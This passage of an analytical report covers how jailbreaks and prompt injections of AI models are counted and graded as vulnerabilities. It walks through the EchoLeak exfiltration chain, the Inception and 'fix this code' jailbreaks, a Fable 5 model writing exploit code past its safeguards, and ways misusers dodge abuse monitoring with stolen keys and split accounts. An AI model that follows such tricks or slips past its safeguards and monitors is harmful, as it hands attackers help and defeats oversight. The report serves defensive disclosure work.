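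NVIDIA compares attacks on models to SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a web form. The database runs the commands, and the fault lies with the application that passed them on. A programmer can prevent SQL injection by sending commands and user data to the database separately. But a language model receives instructions and data as one stream of text, and nobody has found a reliable way to make it follow only the intended instructions.

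Under the CVE Program's rules, this difference determines how many numbers are assigned. If a component can be used securely, each product that uses it insecurely gets its own number; otherwise, a single number must cover all of them. So if no application can safely give a model untrusted text, prompt injection is arguably one flaw in the technology. If an application can do so safely, for instance by having a person approve every message from the model before it is sent, then each application that doesn't has its own flaw. In practice, authorities have mostly assigned numbers to individual applications.

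### What has a number so far

CVE-2024-3303 is a prompt injection flaw in GitLab, a platform where programmers store code and track problems. The record, reproduced in GCVE's *CWE 1427*, describes how an attacker could use prompt injection to extract the contents of a private issue (an entry in GitLab's problem tracker). GitLab fixed the flaw like any other bug, in versions 17.6.5, 17.7.4 and 17.8.2. CIRCL's *Common Weakness Enumeration* shows that CISA's assessment lists exploitation as "none".

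A better-known example is EchoLeak, CVE-2025-32711, which researchers at Aim Security found in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can read a company's email and documents. An attacker could email an employee text containing hidden instructions. If the employee later asked Copilot a question and it retrieved that email as background, the instructions could make it put confidential data in a web address, which the employee's browser would contact automatically. The employee didn't have to click anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in 2025 and said no customers had been affected.

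EchoLeak had to get past several defences, including a classifier for hidden instructions and a filter on links. The classifier bypass alone would probably not have received a CVE number. EchoLeak is clearly a vulnerability because it could be used to steal confidential data, and the whole chain has one number.

GitLab's flaw belongs to the type CWE-1427, in which software builds a prompt from outside data in a way that means the model can't tell users' input from the developer's instructions. CWE, the Common Weakness Enumeration, is a public list of the kinds of mistake that cause vulnerabilities. According to the guidance for CWE-1427, reproduced in CIRCL's *Common Weakness Enumeration*, "the root cause might be a different weakness" in a case of jailbreaking. Filing a jailbreak under CWE-1427, the prompt injection entry, may therefore misdescribe it.

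Only a small minority of flaws with CVE numbers are related to AI. Maugeri (2025), in *AI-related Vulnerabilities within CVEs*, used a system of AI agents to classify about 128,000 records from 2021 to 2025. The system marked 1.57% as related to AI. Two-thirds of these were ordinary flaws in the software that AI products are built from. The rest involved attacks on the AI itself and made up 0.52% of all records, or about 670.

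The KEV catalogue, which requires both a CVE number and evidence of exploitation, includes flaws in AI products. Several are in Langflow, a tool for building AI agents by connecting blocks on a screen. CVE-2025-3248, which CISA added in May 2025, was in a Langflow feature that checks whether code is valid. The feature ran parts of the code while checking it and did not require a login, so anyone who could reach the server could run commands on it. Exploiting the flaw did not require manipulating a model, and it would have been just as serious in software without one.

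No entry in the catalogue appears to concern a model's behaviour. Garrity's 28 exploited flaws in AI products from the first half of 2026 were also bugs in the surrounding tools. We can infer little from this about how often people exploit model flaws, because a jailbreak without a CVE identifier can't enter the catalogue, however many criminals use it.

### What developers accept as a flaw

Most jailbreaks will never reach a numbering authority, so in practice the developer decides whether they count. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, studied how 264 AI vendors handle vulnerability reports. They took the vendors from product lists in nine AI categories published by Gartner, a market research firm. They searched for each vendor's disclosure policy on its website, on bug bounty platforms, and in the standard file where many sites publish a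 security contact.

The study found no public way to report a vulnerability at 96 vendors, or 36%. Another 40% ran bug bounties, which pay for valid reports. Only 48 vendors, or 18%, mentioned AI risks in their policies, though about half of the companies that provide models did.

The researchers then counted which kinds of AI flaw these policies accept.

| Type of flaw | Policies that accept it | Policies that exclude it |
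|---|---|---|
| Access to data | 9 | 0 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucination (made-up answers) | 1 | 6 |

These numbers are small, and the 27% acceptance rate for jailbreaks is based on only eleven policies. The data also stop in August 2025, and more than fifteen companies had changed their AI policies that year. But the order of the acceptance rates is what one would expect if vendors accept only flaws that resemble ordinary security failures.

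Google excluded jailbreaks on the grounds that a jailbreak only "impacts a user's own session" and that fully mitigating it may be infeasible. Meta excluded issues that testers can't consistently reproduce, and OpenAI excluded issues it can't fix directly. Google's first reason makes sense for a bug bounty meant to protect users from each other. It's a much weaker reason to think a jailbreak harmless, because the victims of ransomware are usually not the people who asked the model to write it.

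A company that excludes a problem from its bounty may still deal with it. Google has a separate programme for abuse risks, and Piao and colleagues describe other vendors that won't pay for AI reports but will accept them through another channel. But where a vendor has no channel at all, a researcher who sees criminals using a jailbreak may have nobody to tell, and the flaw may never get a name that other people can use.

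DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, openly disputed the word "vulnerability". On 25 April 2025 the CERT Coordination Center, a US group that helps researchers and companies handle vulnerability reports, published *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (VU#667211). The note describes two tricks that worked on many chatbots with almost identical wording. In one, called Inception, the user asks the model to imagine a fictional scenario and then a second scenario inside it, where the safeguards supposedly don't apply. In the other, the user asks how the model should *not* reply to a request, and then alternates between forbidden and normal questions. The first worked on eight services and the second on seven, and DeepSeek was on both lists.

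DeepSeek replied that the "internal parameters" and "system prompt" in the example it had received were made up by the model, so no information had leaked. It therefore considered the report "a traditional jailbreak attack" and not an "architectural-level vulnerability". The note lists DeepSeek as "Not Affected" by Inception.

DeepSeek's point about terminology was reasonable, because a leak of real internal data would clearly be a vulnerability under the CVE definition, whereas a jailbreak may not be. But DeepSeek conceded that the jailbreak had worked. A security officer who read only the status line could conclude that criminals can't use Inception on DeepSeek's model, which is nearly the opposite of what DeepSeek had told the centre. Anyone tracking exploitation would do better to record whether the trick works separately from whether the developer calls it a vulnerability.

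### Fifty wordings and four models

The CERT Coordination Center described the two tricks in one note, gave each its own sub-number, and listed the services under each. It could have counted fifteen flaws instead, one for each listed pairing of trick and service. The choice affects what it means to say that someone has exploited "the flaw".

Suppose a researcher finds a trick that works in fifty wordings on four models. Models A and B come from the same developer and share a classifier, while C and D come from two other developers and each has its own. A criminal then uses one of the fifty wordings on model B to write malware.

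| What counts as one flaw | Number of flaws | What the criminal has exploited |
|---|---|---|
| Each wording on each model | 200 | One flaw, leaving 199 with no known exploitation |
| The technique | 1 | The only flaw, which all four models have |
| The safeguard that failed | 3 | The flaw in the classifier that A and B share |
| The model version | 4, and more with each release | The flaw in the current version of B |

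If each wording of a prompt counts as a separate flaw, the label "actively exploited" becomes useless. A criminal can change a few words and be exploiting a "new" flaw, and the developer could truthfully say that almost none of its flaws are known to have been exploited.

Counting by technique is natural for the person who discovers the technique, and it gets a warning to every developer that might need one. But it overstates the evidence, because nobody has yet attacked C or D. Their developers might face questions, or even a legal deadline, because of a crime committed with a competitor's product.

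The model version is the most precise unit and the easiest to check, but developers replace their models often. If B's successor counts as a different product with a different flaw, it will have no record of exploitation when it is released, even if the same wording still works on it.

The safeguard is probably the best unit, because it is what the developer will repair. An attack on B is also good evidence of danger to A, since the same classifier protects both. The CVE Program's rules lead to the same answer if a classifier counts as code. An authority that is unsure whether engineers could fix two issues independently should assign one number, so the fifty wordings count as one flaw. Products that are vulnerable because they share code must share a number, and products that don't share it should have separate numbers. That gives one flaw for A and B, one for C and one for D.

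However, outsiders usually can't tell which safeguard failed. A researcher can see that model B answered, but not whether the classifier missed the request or was never switched on. So a report will normally start with a technique, and each developer will have to work out which of its own safeguards failed. If there is no classifier and the model itself should have refused, the safeguard is the model's training, and the flaw belongs to that model and any later versions that inherit it. If there is no safeguard, there is no technique to name either, so the flaw is best named by describing the behaviour, such as "undresses people in photos".

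When a fix is incomplete, the CVE Program lets the numbering authority either keep the old number or assign a new one for what remains. For model flaws, it would be wiser to keep the old number, because developers will retrain their classifiers many times without completely stopping a technique, and a new number each time would separate the flaw from the evidence that people have exploited it.

A standard form would make this easier to record. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) proposed one for flaws in general-purpose AI systems, as well as legal protection for researchers and a way to pass reports on to every developer affected. The paper uses the broader word "flaw" to cover safety as well as security problems, which avoids the argument DeepSeek had with the CERT Coordination Center. On the form, the reporter states which system and version they used, what happened,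 how to reproduce it and which policy the behaviour violated. There are more questions for cases involving real-world harm or a malicious actor.

The question about policy helps sort cases, because a reporter who can't name even an implicit policy may have found a permitted capability. The further questions separate the flaw's existence from the evidence that anyone has exploited it. In the example, the researcher would file the technique with several of the fifty wordings and list all four models as affected. When the criminal's conversation was discovered, the developer of A and B would add its date, the version of B, the wording used and the classifier that had missed it. The entries for C and D would still list a flaw with no known exploitation.

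## Judging a single jailbreak report

A jailbreak report usually comes from a researcher who deliberately bypassed a safeguard and wants the developer to know. It can show that the bypass works, how often, and on which versions of which models. However alarming the model's answers look, the report doesn't show that anyone hostile has exploited the flaw unless the researcher also came across a victim or a criminal's prompts.

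In June 2026 the US government acted on one such report, and Anthropic's most capable public model went offline about a day later.

### Fable 5 goes offline

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both use the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a few partners in Project Glasswing, a programme for defensive security work. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and relied on its safeguards to keep people from using the model to find and exploit software flaws.

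Anthropic didn't expect those safeguards to be perfect. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), a paper from the think tank CNAS that cites Anthropic's documentation, reports that testers at the UK AI Security Institute had developed a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours and extended it to longer agent tasks within days. Anthropic maintained that no tester had found a universal jailbreak, so it presumably judged this one narrower.

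On the evening of Thursday 11 June, Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, called administration officials about a report by its researchers. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* adds that at least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning. It isn't clear who proposed the testing. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) cites a Politico source who said the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the new model. Amazon declined to discuss the details.

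Officials spent hours on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at the company told Axios that, in a 1 p.m. call, officials gave it 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat", without explaining further. The formal order arrived at 5:21 p.m. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes it as an export control directive that barred all foreign nationals from both models, including those living in the United States and those working for Anthropic. The company could not reliably check its customers' nationality, so it switched the models off for everyone. By about 10 p.m. users had lost access to Fable 5, which had been public for less than four days.

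David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science and technology advisers, gave the administration's account on X the next day. According to the summary in Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026), he said a partner trusted by both the administration and Anthropic had found a way through the guardrails that separate the consumer model from Mythos's full cyber capabilities. He said the administration asked Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, to fix the bypass or withdraw the model, and Amodei refused. Sacks added that Anthropic itself had lobbied the government to regulate Mythos as a cyberweapon, and argued that it is hard to call a bypass that lets people use a cyberweapon anything but serious.

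Anthropic disputes parts of this. In Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), a source close to the company denies that Anthropic refused to resolve the issue, and Anthropic says the government had explicitly approved Fable 5's release. Officials also gave more than one reason for the order. Sacks wanted a repair, but an official said in Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026) that the model had to stay locked down until the government had hardened its national security apparatus, which repairing Fable 5 would not have achieved.

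On 26 June the government approved the return of Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models. Fable 5 came back the next day with a new classifier that blocks the technique in Amazon's report.

### Reproducing the result

The developer first tries to reproduce the result by sending the same prompt to the same model version by the same route, since a website and a cloud platform may have different safeguards. It then sends the request without the trick. If the model still answers, the trick didn't bypass anything.

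Katie Moussouris, in *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, describes how Amazon's researchers gave Fable 5 open-source code with known CVEs, as well as new code in which they had planted vulnerabilities. The model refused when they asked it to "review the code for security issues", but complied when they asked it to "fix this code". They then turned its output into scripts for testing the patches through a manual, multi-step process. Kahn (2026), in *‘Fix this code’*, explains that this could also help an attacker because the model has to find a vulnerability before it can fix it, so someone could use the same request to locate weaknesses in other people's code.

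The developer should also record how much of the work people did after the model answered. In the Washington Examiner's *Amazon researchers used Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses* (2026), Moussouris says the test scripts "could be turned into proof of concept code", which implies that someone with the right skills would still have to do more work. But Anthropic later disclosed that in one case Fable 5 itself had produced code showing how to exploit a vulnerability.

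The next step is to estimate the success rate, because a reporter may send in the one conversation that worked and leave out forty that didn't. If the developer repeats the attempt 20 times and it works 7 times, the best estimate is 35%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 15% to 59%. The developer should also vary the task, since repeating one request on one file reveals little about other files. Neither Anthropic nor Moussouris has given a figure for how often "fix this code" worked on the original Fable 5, so outsiders can't easily judge how reliable the technique was.

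### What weaker models could do

The developer then gives the same tasks to weaker models that are already widely available. If those models produce the same output, the jailbreak has given an attacker nothing new, at least on those tasks.

Anthropic found that other models, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities as Fable 5. Every model it tested, including the much less capable Claude Haiku 4.5, could also produce the one exploit demonstration.

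That is good evidence that the outputs in Amazon's report weren't dangerous. It is weaker evidence that the technique wasn't, because the tasks were easy. The vulnerabilities were either already public or planted by the researchers, and a test that every model passes can't show whether one of them could have completed harder tasks. The administration was worried about the capabilities the safeguard was meant to restrict. An official told Axios that other models did not pose the same threat because they did not surpass the bar Mythos had set.

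The blogger thezvi, in *The Once And Future Fable #3*, thinks there was no jailbreak, but gives the best version of the opposing argument, which is that people should worry when a bear gets out of its cage even if it eats only two flowers. The post also proposes a test to settle the matter, using valuable, unpatched software in which Mythos found and exploited a flaw that Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 could not. People who don't know where the flaw is would attack the software using Fable 5 and the alleged jailbreak technique, and their results would be compared with those of people using the weaker models.

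This test would have been better than the one Anthropic described. Anthropic concluded that the technique exposed no capabilities unique to Mythos, but its published comparisons cover only the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report. The experiment would carry some risk because it involves trying to break software people still use, but a developer could run it privately and tell the software's maker about any flaw before making it public.

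### Whether it was a bypass at all

Moussouris, who founded Luta Security and co-authored the international standards for vulnerability disclosure, denies that the researchers bypassed anything. Defenders find flaws, fix them and test the fixes every day, and in her view the prompts worked because they were defensive requests.

Anthropic had given Moussouris the report, and she appeared to be the only outside expert who had read it. In an *Atlantic* article that Willison (2026) excerpts, she says Anthropic is not paying her. About 100 security professionals, including Moussouris, signed an open letter against the controls, but she notes that the other signers hadn't read the report. Their letter therefore can't confirm her description of what Amazon found, though it does support the claim that other models can do similar work.

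Fable 5 refused one request but did much the same work when the researchers reworded it, so there was probably a flaw, though a small one. Anthropic calls it a borderline case that fell within its safety margin of probably harmless requests. That seems right for the patches but less convincing for the exploit demonstration, because Anthropic lists exploit development among the high-risk activities that Fable 5's classifiers should block.

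Moussouris also predicted that any attempt to fix the behaviour would only weaken the model for defenders. The new classifier stops the specific technique almost every time, but it also flags more harmless requests during routine coding, which is roughly the problem she had warned about.

### Who else knew, and what the logs could show

None of this shows whether anyone hostile has used the technique. To get closer to an answer, the developer has to ask who else knows about it. The reporter may have told other people or posted it online, and other researchers may have found it independently. If five people report the same trick in a week, a criminal may well have found it too, though that is only a reason to look for misuse.

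CNAS refers to reports that researchers at Amazon and "several other companies" had jailbroken Fable 5. If they did so independently, the technique was easy to find. But Axios reported only that the other companies had called officials, not that they had found a jailbreak.

The developer also has to search its logs for earlier uses of the technique. Anthropic was well placed to do this because it required 30-day retention of customer data for Fable 5, partly to study jailbreaks. Records from the model's entire time in public use should still have been available when it went offline. Neither Anthropic's statement of 12 June nor its longer account of 30 June mentions such a search. The 12 June statement does say that nobody had disclosed to Anthropic a concerning jailbreak that led to a harmful result, but people can exploit a flaw without anyone telling the developer.

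A search for earlier uses would have been difficult in any case. Programmers ask models to fix code all the time, and an attacker who pastes in someone else's code leaves almost the same record as its owner would. Finding no earlier uses of "fix this code" would therefore mean very little, though it would be fairly reassuring for a more distinctive prompt, such as a long and unusual story that has to appear nearly word for word.

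### The suspicion about China

One press report seemed to supply the missing evidence of exploitation. On 14 June, Nolan wrote in *Fortune*, citing the news site Semafor, that the US government suspected a China-linked group "had already used the jailbreak Amazon discovered". If that suspicion was correct, the group exploited Fable 5's flaw in the wild before the government acted.

Semafor's *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) instead cites one unnamed person who said the White House had acted partly because it suspected that a China-linked group had accessed Mythos. The article doesn't say that the group used Amazon's technique, or any jailbreak. It adds that it was unclear which organisation had gained access, how it did so, and how the White House found out. Tom's Hardware correctly repeated this as a claim about access.

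The difference matters because Mythos has fewer safeguards than Fable 5. A group that could already use Mythos would have had little need for a jailbreak that unlocked some of the same abilities in Fable 5.

The suspicion probably goes back to an earlier incident. Axios reported on 15 June that the administration had first threatened export controls a couple of weeks earlier, after learning that a foreign-based entity with direct ties to the Chinese Communist Party had received access to Mythos. A source close to Anthropic said the incident involved a global telecom company and that Anthropic had revoked the access. According to thezvi, The Verge later confirmed that Semafor's report had confused this incident with the dispute over Fable 5. Fable 5 had not been released at the time, so nobody could have been exploiting a flaw in the public version.

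Officials offered no public evidence that anyone hostile had used the technique. Anthropic told Semafor that the White House had not raised Chinese access to Mythos when they discussed the jailbreak and the export controls. It also said that it prohibits access from within China, which is weaker reassurance because someone could have got around the ban. If CISA's analysts had traced the press claim to its source, as they do for the KEV catalogue, they would have found one anonymous person describing a suspicion about something else.

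### A scale for severity

The dispute would have been easier to settle if the two sides had agreed on how to measure a jailbreak's severity. In early July Anthropic published a draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which it had been working on with its Glasswing partners, including Amazon. In *Safely Releasing Frontier Models to Customers*, AWS welcomed the proposal as a "first structure" for grading such issues and responding to them.

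The scale has four axes.

| Axis | What the grader asks | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far does the jailbreak take attackers beyond the tools they already have? | Widely available tools or models can do the same | The model gives expert-level output, or greatly speeds up experts, with severe consequences |
| Breadth | On how many targets or offensive tasks does it work? | It works on a single vulnerability | It works on many targets or types of attack |
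| Ease of weaponisation | How much effort does it take to turn the known technique into an attack? | It takes skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | How easily can an attacker obtain the technique? | It took months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter is keeping it secret | It is public, or so easy to find that it might as well be |

The grader adds up the four scores and converts the total to a level from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below. A jailbreak that scores zero for capability gain is CJS-0, even if it is easy to use and widely known.

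A grader can raise the calculated level but never lower it. For example, the grader can raise it if the developer can't mitigate the technique soon, if the jailbreak becomes much worse when combined with other known ones, or if a single output is dangerous enough to require a response, such as a new critical vulnerability in widely used software.

*Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) describes two of Anthropic's examples from opposite ends of the scale. Anthropic rates a publicly shared prompt that disables a model's safety behaviour across many offensive tasks as CJS-4, and a harmless SQL injection example of the kind found in common tutorials as CJS-0.

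Another example is Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used logging software that was disclosed in December 2021. If someone had jailbroken a model that month to find the flaw, when no other tool could, the capability gain would have been large. The same jailbreak today would provide no gain, because every scanner detects the flaw. The jailbreak's severity depends on what other tools are available at the time, even though the model does the same thing in both cases.

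On Anthropic's evidence, "fix this code" would be CJS-0, since weaker models could do everything in the report. The administration could reply that the scale measures the capabilities a jailbreak unblocks, which may be greater than those the researchers demonstrated. The draft narrows that disagreement to capability gain, which thezvi's proposed experiment could measure.

The axes don't include observed use by attackers. Suppose a researcher finds a jailbreak that helps experts carry out many kinds of attack, and tells only the developer. The jailbreak gets no points for discoverability but could still receive a high rating, even though no attacker has used it. If a gang jailbreaks a hosted model to write ransomware that several downloadable models would also have written, the capability gain is zero, so that jailbreak starts at CJS-0 even if the gang has used the ransomware on a dozen hospitals.

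Anthropic's list of reasons for raising a level isn't exhaustive, so a grader could raise the level of the gang's jailbreak because of the attacks. In its June account, one example of the most severe class is a jailbreak that attackers are using to devastate power grids or banking systems. But the draft doesn't require a grader to raise the level when the grader learns of attacks.

As other models improve, a jailbreak's capability gain shrinks, so one that was critical one year may be informational the next. But if someone has exploited it, it still counts as exploited, at least under CISA's rules.

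A severity scale can reasonably leave out exploitation, as long as nobody uses the scale alone to set priorities. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* (2026) draws this lesson from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates software flaws from 0 to 10. CVSS scores don't reflect whether anyone is exploiting a flaw, yet for years organisations used them to decide what to repair first. The newsletter also criticises the draft for ignoring where the model runs. The same jailbreak is a much smaller problem in a customer-service chatbot than in an agent that can change a company's live systems. The newsletter also raises the concern that developers would own the scale used to grade their own models, which is about who should apply a threshold.

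CNAS had proposed a different scale on 26 June, a few days before the controls ended. Its axes are universality, depth (whether the jailbreak works only in a single exchange or throughout a long agent task), unlocks (how dangerous the resulting content is) and diffusion (how many people can obtain or reproduce the technique). Depth partly addresses the objection about agents, but the scale also leaves out observed use. An older scheme, 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation*, gives weight to the number of models and vendors a tactic affects, which Anthropic's axes don't measure directly. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance, is also developing a scoring system for AI vulnerabilities generally. As of late November 2026, Anthropic's page still described the CJS scale as an early draft.

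### When anyone can paste the prompt

Discoverability comes closest to measuring exploitation, because if anyone can find a technique, criminals can too. Should a developer then treat a jailbreak as exploited as soon as someone publishes a working prompt?

CISA's rules for software suggest that a report that only demonstrates a jailbreak shouldn't count as evidence of active exploitation. A published proof of concept doesn't count as exploitation for CISA's Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalogue. That makes sense for software, since many published exploits don't work and an attacker also has to find a vulnerable target.

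These obstacles are much smaller for a jailbreak of a hosted model. The target is the same for everyone, and anyone with an account can reach it. An attacker can copy and paste the prompt without knowing how it works. Someone will therefore almost certainly use a published prompt within hours, and it would be surprising if no user ever meant harm. By this argument, waiting for proof of a malicious user only delays the response to exploitation that is already happening.

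The phrase "proof of concept" is also hard to apply to jailbreaks. A researcher can test a WordPress exploit on a private server, but anyone outside the developer has to test a jailbreak of a hosted model on the developer's live system, so every such demonstration is in that sense a real use. Research differs from exploitation here in the person's purpose, and sometimes in whether the developer has given permission. Anthropic has set up a programme on the bug bounty platform HackerOne where researchers can submit possible jailbreaks of Fable 5.

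Publication of a jailbreak seems a poor substitute for evidence that someone has exploited it. Many people who try a published prompt are only curious or checking whether it works. If publication were enough, a developer would have to treat any jailbreak posted in a screenshot as exploited, even one that unlocks nothing useful. Resilient Cyber notes that Pliny the Liberator, a well-known jailbreaker, publicly claimed to have broken Fable 5. Anthropic said on 30 June that all the jailbreaks reported so far appeared to be minor.

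CNAS's diffusion axis usefully distinguishes publishing a technique from publishing a prompt. Some readers will fail to turn a description of a technique into a working jailbreak, whereas a complete prompt leaves them almost no work to do. The developer should reproduce a published prompt immediately and search its logs from both before and after the publication date, because the person who posted it may not have been the first to find it. If the logs show a customer using the prompt to build malware for an attack, the developer has direct evidence of exploitation and no longer needs to infer it from the publication.

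Presuming exploitation is more useful when nobody can search logs for evidence of it. The developer of an open-weight model has no logs of what people do with their copies, and some developers of hosted models may delete their logs before a report arrives. If a complete prompt is public, still works and gives attackers something they couldn't easily get elsewhere, it makes sense to presume that someone is exploiting it and to respond accordingly. But that presumption should stay separate from any record of confirmed exploitation, and it wouldn't meet the CRA's requirement of reliable evidence.

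Anthropic described the "Fix this code" technique in its statement of 12 June, as it was taking Fable 5 down, and the press published the exact words within days. By then nobody outside Anthropic could try them on the model, and when it returned on 1 July, the new classifier was in place. Anyone who exploited the flaw at scale would most likely have done so in the few days after release, before the public knew the words.

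## Reading exploitation from a developer's abuse records

A developer usually has its own records of what customers asked for, how the model answered, which classifiers flagged the exchange and which account sent the request. These records, known as abuse telemetry, are the best place to look for evidence that someone has exploited a flaw in the model, and the developer can search them without waiting for a researcher to report a jailbreak. But nearly everything in them is harmless, so the developer has to narrow them down in stages.

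### From a flag to a finding

The process often starts when a classifier scores a conversation as probably harmful and flags it. A flag shows only that the text resembles the classifier's training examples. The model may have refused the request, or the customer may have had a good reason to ask.

The classifier can also miss successful jailbreaks, which matter most. If a developer uses the same classifier to block requests and to flag them, a jailbreak that gets past it receives an answer and leaves no flag. A second classifier run on the whole conversation afterwards is more likely to catch the jailbreak, because its input includes the harmful answer. Some investigations start with a tip rather than a flag. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence*, a page on how the company's investigators work, mentions leads from intelligence partners and public sources.

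Next, software groups the conversations that resemble each other. If two hundred people send nearly the same long, strange story followed by a request for malware, they are probably using the same jailbreak. The grouping doesn't show why they are using it, since they could be members of a criminal forum or students doing an exercise set by their lecturer.

A human reviewer then reads some of the conversations and can usually tell whether the model gave help that the developer had set out to prevent. The customer's purpose is harder to judge, though some conversations contain strong clues, such as stolen passwords or a draft ransom note. A developer normally can't say with any confidence that someone has exploited a flaw in the wild until this review.

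Investigators also look for other accounts under the same control, using evidence such as payment details, internet addresses and repeated phrases. In its June 2026 report *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US*, OpenAI linked a group of ChatGPT accounts to a network on X spreading false claims about a leak of ChatGPT data. The X accounts making those claims had repeatedly amplified X accounts that posted the ChatGPT group's material, and accounts from both sets had quoted the same post within hours of each other. OpenAI also found that one X account had shared images used in an earlier Chinese operation, but it did not consider this enough to connect the two operations. None of the accounts making the false claims appeared to have posted text from OpenAI's models, so the link expanded the case but added no evidence about a model flaw.

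Customers' software connects to a model using an API key, which works like a password. When an attacker uses a stolen key, the account in the developer's logs belongs to a victim, and banning it doesn't identify the attacker. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (10 September 2026) describes a French-speaking hacktivist who ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen keys and mixed the traffic with that of the keys' owners.

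A ban shows that the developer thinks a user broke its rules, but users can do that without exploiting a flaw. Anthropic analysed 832 accounts that it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. About 560 of them (67.3%) had used AI for offensive tooling such as malware, according to a summary by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026). Anthropic tries to prevent this, so many of the 560 probably exploited some flaw, although others may have assembled their tools from harmless-looking pieces. The figure doesn't show how many different flaws they exploited.

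Finally, the developer may notify the authorities, other companies and victims. This can produce evidence the developer lacks, because a victim can check whether the malware in a conversation ever reached its computers. But CISA counts failed attempts as exploitation, so a developer that calls a flaw exploited only after a victim confirms the damage is applying a stricter test than CISA does.

### Ten million conversations a day

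Even a good classifier produces mostly false alarms when its target is rare. In this invented example, a model has 10 million conversations a day, and 100 of them are bypasses, in which someone gets past a safeguard and receives forbidden help. A classifier catches 90% of the bypasses and wrongly flags 0.1% of the other conversations.

The classifier raises 90 correct flags and about 10,000 false ones, so only about 0.9% of the flags are real. Before the classifier runs, the odds that a given conversation is a bypass are about 1 to 100,000. A flag raises those odds to about 1 to 111, because a bypass is 900 times as likely as a harmless conversation to trigger one (90% divided by 0.1%). If each flag took five minutes to review, reading them all would take 105 people one eight-hour day.

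Clustering helps with popular jailbreaks. Suppose 60 of the 90 correctly flagged conversations use variations of one jailbreak, and the software groups them with 40 false alarms from people who were only discussing it. A flag in that group has a 60% chance of being real, so a reviewer who reads ten will probably find about six bypasses. The other 30 are still scattered among 9,960 false alarms, where only 0.3% of flags are real, so an attacker whose method nobody else uses is as hard to find as before.

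Repeated flags on the same account can change the odds even more. If every customer has 20 conversations a day, there are 500,000 customers. Suppose ten of them are responsible for all the bypasses, with ten each. Almost all the offenders will get at least three flags. If false alarms occur at random, an innocent customer has about a one-in-900,000 chance of getting three or more, so on average fewer than one innocent customer a day will reach three. About 95% of the accounts with three or more flags will belong to offenders.

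In practice, though, false alarms aren't random. If 500 of the innocent customers test security for a living and each gets ten false flags a day, they account for half of all the false alarms. About 510 accounts then have three or more flags, and only 2% of those belong to offenders. The reviewer needs other information to tell offenders from testers, such as whether the customer has permission to attack the systems.

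An offender can also avoid notice by opening ten accounts and using each for a single bypass. Each account then has at most one or two flags, like thousands of innocent ones. If investigators discover that the same bank card paid for all ten, they can combine the flags and see the pattern. A shared internet address is weaker evidence that accounts belong to one person, because everyone at a university may use the same one.

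No developer knows the true number of bypasses, which the example assumes to be 100. Ten of the 100 raise no flag. If reviewers read 10,000 unflagged conversations chosen at random, they would have only about a 1% chance of finding even one of the ten. A developer can estimate how much its classifier catches by planting known jailbreaks in the traffic, but this reveals little about unknown jailbreaks.

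This matters for Fable 5 because it was unclear whether anyone hostile had used the "fix this code" technique before the model went offline. Anthropic says in its September report, which covers activity it disrupted up to August, that it found no malicious cyber activity on Fable or Mythos models. That is only mildly reassuring, since hostile uses of the technique are hard to tell from ordinary programming.

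### What the enforcement reports of 2026 record

Outsiders can't see the flags, so they rely on the enforcement reports that developers publish. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each released one between September and November 2026.

Developers usually write up a case because it is unusual. Anthropic says its September cases "aren't typical misuse" and that it chose the most notable and novel ones. OpenAI considered one of its June cases significant because Chinese operators were posting attacks on the construction of US data centres, even though few people seem to have seen them. In May, Google highlighted the first attacker it had seen using a zero-day exploit (one for a flaw the software's maker doesn't yet know about) that it believed was developed with AI. Reports selected this way can't show how common exploitation is, because criminals could use an ordinary jailbreak every day without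 it ever appearing in one.

The developers also count different things. The table compares three cases from Anthropic's September report with the two in OpenAI's June report. GTG stands for Generative Threat Group, Anthropic's label for an actor that abuses AI.

| Case | What the developer counts | Refusals it mentions | Harm it reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTG-20006, Russian espionage (Anthropic) | More than 20 organisations targeted | None | Theft of more than 300,000 national identity records, among other data |
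| GTG-50029, the French-speaking hacktivist (Anthropic) | 42 targets, at least 14 of them breached | None | Theft of an estimated 12 to 26 GB of databases |
| GTG-04001, Russian propaganda in the Central African Republic (Anthropic) | One account | Claude refused to name real people as militants | Daily broadcasts on a local radio station |
| "Data Center Bandwagon", Chinese posts about US electricity prices (OpenAI) | One cluster of accounts, size not given | ChatGPT refused to write personal attacks on a dissident | No evidence that the posts spread beyond the operation |
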